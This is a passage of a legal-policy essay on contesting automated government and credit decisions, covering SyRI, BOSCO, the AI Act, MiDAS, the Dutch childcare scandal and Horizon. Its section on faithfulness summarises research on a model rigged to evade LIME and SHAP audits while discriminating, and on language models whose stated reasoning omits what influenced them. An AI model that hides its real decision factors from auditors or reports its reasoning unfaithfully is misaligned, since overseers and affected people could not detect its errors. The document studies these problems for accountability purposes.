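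On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the state did not appeal. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but they could not verify that SyRI struck the fair balance required of any interference with private life. The state described SyRI as a fairly simple comparison of data, while the groups that had sued called it closer to large-scale profiling. The court could not tell which description was accurate because the state had not shown it the model. Authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, which created a risk of discrimination that no outsider could test for.

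The government's worry about fraudsters was reasonable. Publishing an income limit does little harm, since a tenant who arranges to earn less really does earn less. But a fraudster who knows that low water use suggests an empty flat can leave a tap running. This risk is a reason to keep some indicators from the public, but a poor reason to keep them from a judge.

### A credit score and a trade secret

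In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered another reason companies have for secrecy. A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found she could not afford it. The company that ran the check told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

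In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this did not explain the refusal. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although it had provided nothing new. CK sued again. This time the court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the company's answer.

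The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people who are subject to fully automated decisions "a genuine right to an explanation" so that they can contest those decisions. The company therefore has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

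The Court added that a system's complexity does not excuse anyone from explaining it. The Venice Commission's checklist leaves open whether the duty to explain lapses when nobody can explain the system. Under the GDPR the duty evidently remains, so a lender that cannot explain its model should presumably use another model or stop automating the decision.

Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court rejected that blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Hague judges could have used this procedure for SyRI if the state had been willing to show them the model.

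The ruling is less satisfactory on CK's main difficulty, that the explanation she received appeared to be false. The Court said the company must explain why the score it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal, but it did not give her the expert's list or any other means of checking the new explanation herself. A data protection authority can demand whatever it needs to investigate, but someone must first suspect that the explanation is wrong, which would have been harder if CK's had been plausible.

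### BOSCO

Later that year, Spain's Supreme Court dealt with checking more directly in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025). Since 2017, Spanish electricity companies have used a government program called BOSCO to find out which customers qualify for a discount for vulnerable households. An employee enters the customer's details, and BOSCO consults official records and returns a green or red flag. The company must follow the result. BOSCO gives a reason if it cannot complete the check, but a customer who fails learns only that she has failed.

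Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, asked for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code in September 2018. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. The ministry handed over a functional analysis, which describes what the program does, and a set of test cases showing how it should treat different applicants. Civio argued that these documents were not enough because BOSCO had made mistakes. It had rejected widows who qualified, and large families had to provide a form of consent that the law did not require.

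Two lower courts rejected Civio's claim. They reasoned that BOSCO was only a tool, and that anyone unhappy with a decision could challenge it directly. They also accepted official evidence that attackers might use the code to find unknown weaknesses and reach sensitive data, including whether an applicant had suffered domestic violence. Civio (2025) reports that one government expert also warned of criminals mining cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers.

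On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that Civio was entitled to the code. It reasoned that the grounds for an automated decision lie in the parameters that the code sets. A functional explanation describes what the program is meant to do, but only the code lets someone check exactly whether its instructions match the law, such as whether `< 12` matches "within twelve months" in the tenant's case. The judges also noted that an automated error repeats across many applicants, that refused customers could not learn the reasons, and that Spain had no independent authority to check such programs.

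The court then weighed the government's objections. Copyright protects the code, but the state had written the program to carry out a public task and was not trying to recover an investment by selling it. A confidentiality agreement or a ban on reuse could deal with most of the remaining risk. As for security, the government's own experts had said that disclosure makes the weaknesses of any program more serious. If that were enough to refuse access, nobody could obtain any public code. The court added that outside scrutiny can also make a program safer, and pointed out that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. BOSCO's code contains no personal data about applicants.

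Wisner Glusko's *The Impact of the Bosco Case* calls the ruling a turning point. Civio says it now applies to every program public bodies use in ways that affect citizens. That seems too strong, because the court said that transparency may *sometimes* require access to code, and it relied on features that other systems may lack, such as public ownership and a connection with social rights. A council that rents its benefits software from a company could make a stronger copyright argument.

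The court also rejected Civio's claim that the program was itself a kind of legal act, although Italy's Council of State had described the algorithm that assigned teachers that way. In Spain, access to code therefore rests on freedom of information law, and judges have to weigh the competing interests case by case.

*Dun & Bradstreet* and BOSCO are compatible, although one court found a formula insufficient and the other found a plain description insufficient, because CK and Civio needed disclosure for different purposes. CK needed to understand a decision about herself, and thousands of lines of code would have helped her little. Civio wanted to audit a program on behalf of many people, and an auditor cannot verify a program from a paragraph written for its users. A legal order therefore needs both kinds of disclosure.

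Source code alone is not enough even for auditors, who also need to know that the version they receive is the one that made the decisions. Correct code still produces wrong results when the records are wrong, and BOSCO depends on data held by other agencies. Some mistakes can be found without the code, like those Civio had already reported.

A more basic difficulty is getting the authority to comply. Civio still had no code at the end of 2025, more than three months after its victory. It had also counted over 1,200 transparency rulings that Spanish public bodies had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, 324 of them at national level.

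### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers fully automated decisions. The EU's AI Act adds one that can also apply when an official makes the decision with an AI system's help.

The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, and imposes its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as machinery. Annex III lists others by their use, including assessing people's eligibility for essential public benefits, scoring their credit and screening job applicants. Lighter transparency duties apply to chatbots and generated content, and general-purpose models have separate rules. The Act divides responsibilities between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. In the tenant's case, the provider would be the software company and the deployer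 would be the council.

Under Article 86, a person can ask a deployer to explain a decision it based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This roughly covers the legal ground, the facts and some of the logic, but not the code.

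The right has several gaps:

- It does not cover systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply.
- EU or national law may restrict it, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.
- A system used for a listed purpose may escape the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people.
- Software that merely follows rules written by people is generally not "AI" under the Act at all.

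The last gap is the strangest, because BOSCO and the Robodebt calculation would probably both fall outside Article 86, even though simple programs like these are the easiest to explain.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025 and its rules on general-purpose models in August 2025, and most of the rest was due to follow on 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus*, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

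Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is one of the postponed rules. A council could argue in late 2026 that no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet. The tenant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which anyone can read, and that if the legislature had meant to postpone the right, it would have said so.

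The council's reading seems slightly more natural, but the point is open. If the tenant is right, the council would have to explain the system before its supplier has to provide documentation that makes the output interpretable, a duty that does not start until December 2027. Until then, the tenant would be safer relying on the GDPR or on national administrative law.

### What a technical explanation states

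Suppose the council now uses a machine-learning system to decide which claims to hold back. To keep the arithmetic simple, imagine that the trained model is a short points formula:

score = 20 + 6 × (house moves in three years) + 4 × (months of irregular pay)

The council holds back any claim that scores 50 or more. The tenant has moved three times and had four months of irregular pay, so her claim scores 20 + 18 + 16 = 54.

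A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result. If she had moved only twice, she would have scored 48 and the council would have paid her. It is also true that with two months of irregular pay she would have scored 46. Someone has to choose which statement to send her, and the choice affects what she thinks she should dispute.

A *feature-weight* explanation divides the tenant's score among the inputs by comparing her with someone else. An average claimant, who has moved once and had one month of irregular pay, scores 30. The tenant scores 24 points more, 12 for her moves and 12 for her pay. But compared with a typical young renter, who has also moved three times and had one irregular month, her moves add nothing and her pay adds 12. Both explanations describe the model accurately, and they differ only because they compare her with different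 people.

She could ignore the explanations and read the rule because the formula is this short. For a formula with millions of numbers, the explanation is an estimate made by changing the inputs and watching the output, so it may also be wrong.

An explanation of one decision can also miss a fault in the system as a whole. Kirat and colleagues reproduce an artificial example in which a model trained to minimise its average error was correct for 97 per cent of a majority group and 58 per cent of a minority. When training focused on the worst-served group instead, the figures were 83 and 82 per cent. A list of a minority applicant's own features would not show her which objective had been chosen. The Dutch Council of State wanted ministers to publish this kind of choice.

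### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what made the system produce its output. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a developer can deliberately make an explanation unfaithful. LIME and SHAP are popular methods that produce feature weights by testing the model on altered versions of a case. The researchers built a model that could usually recognise the altered cases. It discriminated by race in real cases but not in altered ones, so the explanations could attribute its decisions to harmless features. An authority that receives only the explanations could miss the discrimination, but it would have a much better chance of finding it if it could run the model on real cases.

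Language models can explain themselves in ordinary sentences that resemble legal reasons. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Harry Mayne and colleagues asked several models to make a prediction and then say what change to the input would have altered it. The Court of Justice thought this kind of explanation might satisfy the GDPR. The models usually suggested changes far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, they often proposed one that did not alter their prediction. A tenant who relied on such advice might change the wrong thing and be refused again.

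*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When the models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, and the study used exam questions rather than benefit claims. Still, the result is grounds for caution about treating a model's stated reasons as a record of how it reached a decision.

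These experiments count only against particular methods of explanation. Anyone can check a counterfactual by making the change it describes and running the system again. The council should do this before sending the letter, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Whether a faithful explanation is a legal reason

Even a perfect explanation of the points formula would not justify refusing the tenant, because the statutory test is her income, and having moved house three times is not part of that test. The score may be a good reason to look at her claim more carefully, as the annual tax figure was in Robodebt. But if the council refuses her because of the score, a faithful explanation will show that it had no lawful reason.

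The position is different when the law requires a prediction. A lender has to judge whether a customer is likely to repay, and irregular pay is relevant to that. "Your income varied too much in the last six months" could then be both the cause of the refusal and a justification for it. But the law may forbid the use of some factors that predict well, and other factors may act as proxies for them. An explanation that mentions a postcode does not show whether the postcode is acting as a proxy for ethnicity.

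A technical explanation can form part of a legal reason, but someone still has to connect it to the legal test and answer what the person said. A language model might draft that answer competently, but the council then has to adopt it and be ready to defend it before a tribunal.

### Human reasons

An obvious reply is that people do no better. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but they explained their choice by its quality, and almost all denied that its position could have influenced them. An official who refuses the tenant because he is tired or dislikes her accent will likewise write that her income is too high, and he may even believe it. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues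 ask whether people hold machines to a double standard and argue that explanations of algorithms need not be more detailed than those we accept from humans.

This reply is right about the duty to give reasons. Courts ask whether an official's reasons are lawful, fit the evidence and deal with the dispute, without requiring a complete account of his thinking. If the reasons in the council's letter meet that test, it would be odd to reject the letter merely because a model wrote the first draft. Coglianese's comparison with the food inspector's thermometer also has some force here.

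The comparison with human officials is less convincing as an argument against further disclosure. A prejudiced official decides only some of the claims, whereas a single model may decide all of them. Giving reasons was also never the only protection against hidden motives. Courts look at an official's emails and at how he treated similar people, and equality law lets claimants use statistics. The equivalents for a model are its test results, its past decisions and access to the model itself.

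Those equivalents can be better than anything available when a person makes the decision. If the council has kept the version of the model it used to refuse the tenant's claim, a court can order the claim to be run again with only her ethnicity changed. The same test would not work on an official, who could not be expected to decide the claim again as if for the first time.

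## Notice, hearing and proof

A court can order the council to rerun a claim only if someone brings the claim to court. To win that order, the tenant has to hear about the decision in time, find out what the council thinks she did, obtain evidence and convince a judge with it. The protections she is owed along the way, chiefly notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker, are called *due process*. *Contestability* is whether she can use them in practice. Automation can stop her at any of these steps.

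### Fraud by default in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a $47 million system called MiDAS to detect fraud. The program compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. If the two differed, the agency sent the claimant a questionnaire and gave her ten days to answer.

The questionnaire often went to an online account that the claimant had stopped checking when she found work. It asked whether she had intentionally provided false information, without telling her what the agency thought was false. If she did not reply, the system recorded a finding of fraud without requiring an official to look at the case. The agency then demanded the benefit back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and could take the money from her wages or tax refund. Some findings came from spreading a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, the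 same mistake behind Robodebt.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the period up to August 2015. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them without human involvement, and 85 per cent of these did not hold up. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, of which 44 per cent did not hold up.

The system also shifted the burden of proof to the claimant. To establish fraud, a state normally has to show that a person made a false statement and meant to deceive. The agency treated a discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire together as proof of fraud, even though an employer's typing error can produce a discrepancy and someone who has changed her email address may not answer a questionnaire. To clear herself, the claimant had to prove that she had been honest about a week several years earlier, without knowing which week.

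In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed a claim against officials to go ahead, holding that people already had a clearly established right to notice and a chance to be heard before the state takes their property. As with Robodebt, existing legal principles were enough to condemn the scheme.

### The *Mathews* test

US courts decide how much procedure a person is owed by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge lost his disability benefit after officials reviewed his file. He argued that he should have had a hearing before the payments stopped, and not only afterwards. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

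- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how far further safeguards would reduce it;
- the public interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost. The Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, and that officials can usually assess medical reports without a hearing. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that after the benefits stopped, the Eldridges lost their home and furniture and the family slept in one bed.

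The Court did not turn its test into a formula, but a simplified version shows how it works. A further safeguard is worth having if:

reduction in the risk of error × harm from an error > cost of the safeguard

Suppose an agency uses a program to make fraud findings, and one in ten is wrong because of a single faulty rule. Each wrong finding costs the accused person $4,000 in repayments, penalties and the debts that follow. A hearing held before the agency collects any money costs $500 and catches nine errors in ten. An audit of the program costs $200,000, however many findings there are, and has a 50 per cent chance of exposing the faulty rule before it harms anyone.

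| | 100 findings | 40,000 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of hearings for everyone | $50,000 | $20 million |
| Harm the hearings prevent | $36,000 | $14.4 million |
| Cost of the audit | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Harm the audit prevents, on average | $20,000 | $8 million |

Hearings for everyone fail the test at both scales because their costs and benefits grow together. The audit would cost more than the harm it prevents at a hundred findings, break even at a thousand, and prevent forty times as much harm as it costs at 40,000. A court that considers only whether this claimant should have had a hearing will overlook the audit, whose cost per finding falls as the number of findings grows. But the audit does not replace hearings, because it would not reveal that one employer had typed the wrong wage.

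The result also depends heavily on the error rate. If 85 per cent of findings are wrong, as in Michigan, a $500 hearing prevents an average of $3,060 in harm and easily passes. But an agency that holds few hearings and does no audits will not know its error rate. Even in *Mathews*, the parties' figures for how often the agency reversed its decisions ranged from 3.3 per cent of all denials to 58.6 per cent of those that claimants had pursued to a hearing.

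The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected soon after the judgment that the test values procedure only for its accuracy. A person the state falsely accuses of fraud is wronged even if she gets all her money back, and the formula above has no term for that wrong. A court could count the accusation itself as part of the private interest, although the harm would be hard to quantify.

### Technological due process

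In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that US law lets the public comment when an agency makes a general rule, and lets a person have a hearing when the agency applies a rule to her. Software can bypass both protections, because a programmer can change a rule without public comment while coding it, and the program then applies the changed rule without a hearing. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

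Citron proposed several remedies. Systems should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that a notice can state them. Hearing officers should learn how computers go wrong, and should explain in detail any reliance on a computer's output. Agencies should publish their code and test it regularly. She also argued that courts applying *Mathews* should look beyond the individual case. Correcting a program benefits everyone whose claim later goes through it, so paying an expert to examine it can be worthwhile even if the expense seems extravagant for one claimant's food stamps.

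An audit trail would have shown people in Michigan which week and which employer were in question. It would not have helped those who never opened the account, who would have benefited more from a rule that failing to respond proves nothing. Audit trails also suit rule-based systems best, since a machine-learning system may have no list of rules to record.

### Evidence the claimant cannot get

Idaho pays for care that allows adults with developmental disabilities to live at home. In 2011 the state began using a formula to set each person's budget, and many budgets fell sharply. The state's letters to recipients gave the new amount but did not explain it. When people asked, the state replied that the formula was a trade secret.

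The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which became a class action for about 4,000 people. The litigation forced the state to disclose the formula, a spreadsheet built from past records. The state had discarded about two-thirds of those records because of errors and gaps, and had not properly checked whether the rest were representative. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept budgets at their earlier level until the state sent adequate notices. In March 2016 the trial judge, B. Lynn Winmill, ruled that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated due process.

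The two rulings dealt with different faults. A better letter would have let a family dispute its budget, but the hearing officer would still have started from an unreliable number. No family could have discovered this from its own file, because the fault was in records about other people.

The Houston teachers' case was harder because the school district did not have the evidence either. From 2011, the district used value-added scores to help decide which teachers to dismiss. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores by comparing pupils' test results with the results its model predicted. SAS kept its code secret, so the district could not check the scores.

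In May 2017, Judge Stephen Smith allowed the teachers' procedural claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. Their expert had limited access to the system during the case but could not reproduce the scores. The judge rejected the teachers' other main constitutional claims. He accepted that a crude measure may be rational and that SAS was entitled to keep its trade secrets. But he wrote that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets intact. The district settled that October, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

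The Houston case also shows that a system's design can give an agency a reason not to correct an individual error. Each teacher's score depended on everyone else's, so recalculating one could change the rest, and the district told teachers that it would not correct individual errors for that reason. In Robodebt, by contrast, the department could settle with one person and continue the scheme as before.

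### When the courts agree with the agency

For years, access to an independent court did not help families in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to choose which claims officials should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how lacking Dutch nationality raised a claimant's risk score. The authority also stopped payments to groups of parents because it suspected the agency that had arranged their childcare.

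The amounts that parents had to repay followed from an "all or nothing" reading of the statute, not from the model. Suppose a mother received €12,000 for the year and had to contribute €600 of her own, but could prove she had paid only €300. A proportionate authority might have recovered a few hundred euros. The Dutch authority would have demanded the whole €12,000, and if it thought she was seriously at fault, it would also have refused her a reasonable repayment plan.

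She had to prove that she had paid the full costs, and officials often did not tell her which document was missing. When some parents finally obtained their files, they found page after page blacked out. The authority had also withheld relevant documents from the courts.

The Dutch Council of State accepted the all-or-nothing reading for years, reasoning that the statute left no room for a partial allowance. Some lower courts tried to soften the outcome, but the Council overturned their rulings, and most judges then followed its interpretation. On 23 October 2019 it changed its position and held that the authority could weigh the consequences and reduce the claim, although parliament had not amended the provision.

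A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020. It blamed ministers, officials and parliament, and found that the administrative courts had helped sustain a harsh practice that the statute did not require. The government resigned the following month. In 2021 the Council's president apologised, and a group of lower-court judges published a critical review of their own rulings. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

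This complicates the idea that an independent channel is enough for law to govern a system. The Council of State did not depend on the tax authority's software, but it had accepted the authority's reading of the statute and placed the burden of proof on the parents. Given those two rulings, even a fair hearing would not have saved the mother who could prove only €300 from ruin.

### The presumption that computers work

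English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it hard to comply with and believed that most computer errors were either obvious or due to faulty data entry.

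The Post Office had asked for the change. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office began prosecuting sub-postmasters with evidence from its Horizon accounting software in 2000, the year the repeal took effect, and obtained more than 700 convictions by 2015. Unlike the faults the Law Commission had described, Horizon's produced believable shortfalls in the accounts of people who had entered everything correctly.

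Suppose Horizon shows that a branch is £10,000 short. The prosecution still has to prove theft beyond reasonable doubt, but the presumption lets it treat the shortfall as real. The sub-postmaster then has to explain where the money went, which she can't do if none was missing. She may rebut the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that she is unlikely to get the evidence she needs without access to the computer system. The Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled access to Horizon.

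Seema Misra blamed Horizon at her trial in 2010. Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, telling the House of Lords that she was eight weeks pregnant when she went to prison on her son's tenth birthday. In the same debate, Lord Beamish described a sub-postmistress who defended herself and explained to the judge why the computer was wrong. He said the judge dismissed her argument out of hand.

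The presumption was only one cause of the convictions. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in April 2021, it relied on the Post Office's failure to investigate Horizon's problems and disclose them to the defence, as the law already required. Section 69 might not have prevented the convictions. The House of Lords had ruled in 1993 that a witness familiar with a computer's operation could vouch for it without being a computer expert, and the witness who vouched for the tills in that case was a store detective. The Post Office also prosecuted people in the 1990s using an earlier program called Capture, while section 69 was still in force.

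### Reform in late 2026

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which sought views on changing the presumption. A year later it had not announced a decision. Baroness Chakrabarti then proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. The legal reform charity JUSTICE supported her proposal in a briefing, *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), as a safeguard against miscarriages of justice.

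Successive governments have resisted reform because nearly every criminal case now involves some computer evidence, such as a text message or a bank statement. Ministers from both main parties have warned of delays if prosecutors had to prove that each device worked. Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, accepts that the presumption speeds up litigation, but calls it naive. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, argued instead that because computer evidence is so pervasive, it can hardly remain above the law.

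Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment in February 2026. By 10 March the government was planning to use court procedure rules instead, leaving the presumption in place. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how someone harmed by a glitch would make their case without proper access to the system.

The committee that writes those rules shared the ministers' worry. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) refer to the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved draft rules to promote compliance with existing law on hearsay and computer records, but only for ministers to discuss with the peers who had raised the issue. The committee's next amendments, the *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*,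 mostly took effect on 5 October and did not deal with computer evidence. The presumption that helped to convict Misra therefore remained in place after both the new Act and the new rules.

According to National Law Review, a draft US federal rule, Rule 707, would require a party offering AI-generated evidence to show that the evidence rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recommended taking no action on the draft for now.

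Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, would place the burden of proving reliability on developers and the prosecution. That seems right where the defendant disputes the output, but excessive where nobody doubts the time on a text message. A workable rule could have two stages. The prosecution would routinely disclose known faults, error reports and recent changes to any system central to its case. If the defendant then raised a specific doubt, for example by pointing to a shortfall that appeared overnight, the prosecution would have to prove that the system was reliable on that point. The defendant would not have to identify the bug, because only someone with access to the system could do that.

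The same division would suit the council. It could rely on its calculator for thousands of undisputed claims, and would have to prove a calculation only when the tenant gave it a reason to check. This is a much lighter burden than having to prove that every computer works correctly, which is what ministers fear.

### How many people appeal

Any protection that depends on people objecting will miss those who do not. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that private Medicare insurers refused 3.2 million requests for treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate cannot be applied to all refusals. The figures also cover refusals by both staff and software. Still, the roughly 2.8 million refusals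 that were not appealed probably contained more than a few mistakes.

Some people do not come forward even after public vindication. The High Court ruled in December 2019 that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust. By January 2024, courts had overturned only about 93 of more than 900 convictions. Some of those convicted had died, and others wanted nothing more to do with courts or the Post Office.

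Ranchordás (2024), in *The invisible citizen in the digital state*, suggests that as government offices close their counters and move their forms online, people lose the human help they once had in learning their rights, and may be unable to contest a decision that ignores their interests. But she doubts that granting more exceptions and longer deadlines is enough, because an administration also has to treat people consistently.

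A low appeal rate can also mislead the agency. If the council refuses 10,000 claims and the tribunal overturns 50, a manager may report that 99.5 per cent of the refusals were sound. But if only 60 tenants appealed, the tribunal overturned most of the refusals it reviewed, and many of the unchallenged ones may also be wrong. The council could check a random sample of those to estimate how many are.

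### How the errors came to light

None of these systems changed because an agency noticed its mistakes through ordinary appeals. Somebody outside had to connect the cases.

| Case | What exposed the fault | What forced a correction |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, 2013–2017 | Lawyers who saw the same pattern among many clients | A federal lawsuit and a review of past findings |
| Idaho, 2011–2016 | Data and a formula disclosed in a class action | A federal judgment |
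| Houston, 2011–2017 | An expert who could not reproduce the scores | A court ruling, then a settlement |
| Dutch childcare benefits, 2013–2020 | A parents' lawyer, the ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament | A change in case law and a parliamentary inquiry |
| Horizon, 2000–2024 | Journalists, a Fujitsu whistleblower and error records disclosed in group litigation | Appeals and an act of parliament |

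Grouping claims made the evidence affordable. Misra faced the Post Office alone, whereas about 550 sub-postmasters shared the cost of the civil case that won access to Fujitsu's records. Legal and funding costs still took most of their £57.75 million settlement. Grouping also helps with proof, because one unexplained shortfall looks like theft, but hundreds of similar ones among people with no criminal record suggest a fault in the software.

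People can form a group only if they know that the same system affected them all. *Legal contestation of artificial intelligence-related decision-making in the United Kingdom* (Drake, Keller and colleagues, 2021) describes a workshop where 33 lawyers, activists and researchers expected legal challenges to automated decisions to keep growing and saw chronic problems with transparency and awareness. Agencies could name the program and its version in every letter at almost no cost, which would let advisers in different towns see that their clients had the same problem.

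Journalists and parliamentary inquiries can investigate without waiting for the right claimant, which a court usually can't do. But they tend to arrive late and choose dramatic cases. A program that wrongly takes £8 a month from a hundred thousand people may never attract a reporter, even though it takes £9.6 million a year.

The broadest correction came in May 2024, when Parliament passed an Act quashing the remaining Horizon convictions that met certain conditions, without requiring anyone to appeal. This reached people whom the courts had not, but Parliament had to overturn verdicts in bulk, normally a job for judges, and accept that some guilty people might benefit. The Act did not cover convictions based on the Capture program, and in June 2026 Flinders (2026) reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office was still opposing an appeal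 against one of them. It also did not cover prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions. Flinders (2026) put these at about 100 in *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews*, and the reviews were still behind schedule in July.

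## Human review of automated decisions

Since most people never appeal, many laws require a human official to check the software's output, or at least to be available when someone objects. Lawmakers hope the official will notice facts that the form had no box for, such as a loan from a tenant's brother. An official can also answer for a decision in a way that a program cannot, and many people feel that a person should look at their case before they lose their rent money.

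In Michigan, fraud findings held up more often when staff had played some part than when MiDAS made them alone, but nearly half of the findings involving staff were still wrong. The cases may also have differed in other ways, so staff involvement may not explain the whole difference.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the council's program marks the tenant's claim for refusal and an officer has to confirm it. His screen shows her name, an income of £1,700 and a button. It doesn't show that £400 of the income came from her brother, so he needs her letter and bank statements, and time to read them. If he has to clear 120 claims in an eight-hour day, he has four minutes for each.

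The reviewer must know what the statute counts as income, and it would help to know how the program tends to go wrong, for example by treating every transfer as earnings. He also needs the power to overrule the program. He doesn't have that power in practice if he has to write a page for his manager whenever he disagrees with the program but can agree with one click.

From 2014, Poland used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Job centre staff could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Staff had little time, tended to think the computer was objective, and worried about having to explain themselves to their superiors. Poland dropped the system in 2019.

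The rate at which reviewers disagree with a program does not prove whether they are reviewing well. A low rate may mean only that the program makes few mistakes, and a higher rate may include correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturned. Suppose the program refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and two officers each review all of them and overturn 60. Both officers have a disagreement rate of 6%, regardless of how many of the claims they overturned were among the 100 wrongly refused.

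| | Careful officer | Careless officer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals overturned | 50 | 6 |
| Correct refusals overturned | 10 | 54 |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 50 | 94 |
| All errors after review | 60 | 148 |

The careless officer does no better than someone picking files at random, and leaves more errors than the program made by itself. A manager who sees only how often each officer disagrees with the program can't tell the two officers apart. The council could do so by slipping in refusals it already knows are wrong and counting how many each officer catches.

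### Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the GDPR, the best-known European rule on human review of automated decisions, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give her side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

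An organisation can avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in 2018 with guidance that requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes how Amsterdam's Court of Appeal treated several processes at the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola as automated decisions, including the deactivation of drivers suspected of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the fraud cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was more than symbolic.

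Another way out is to split the work between two organisations. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had given it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

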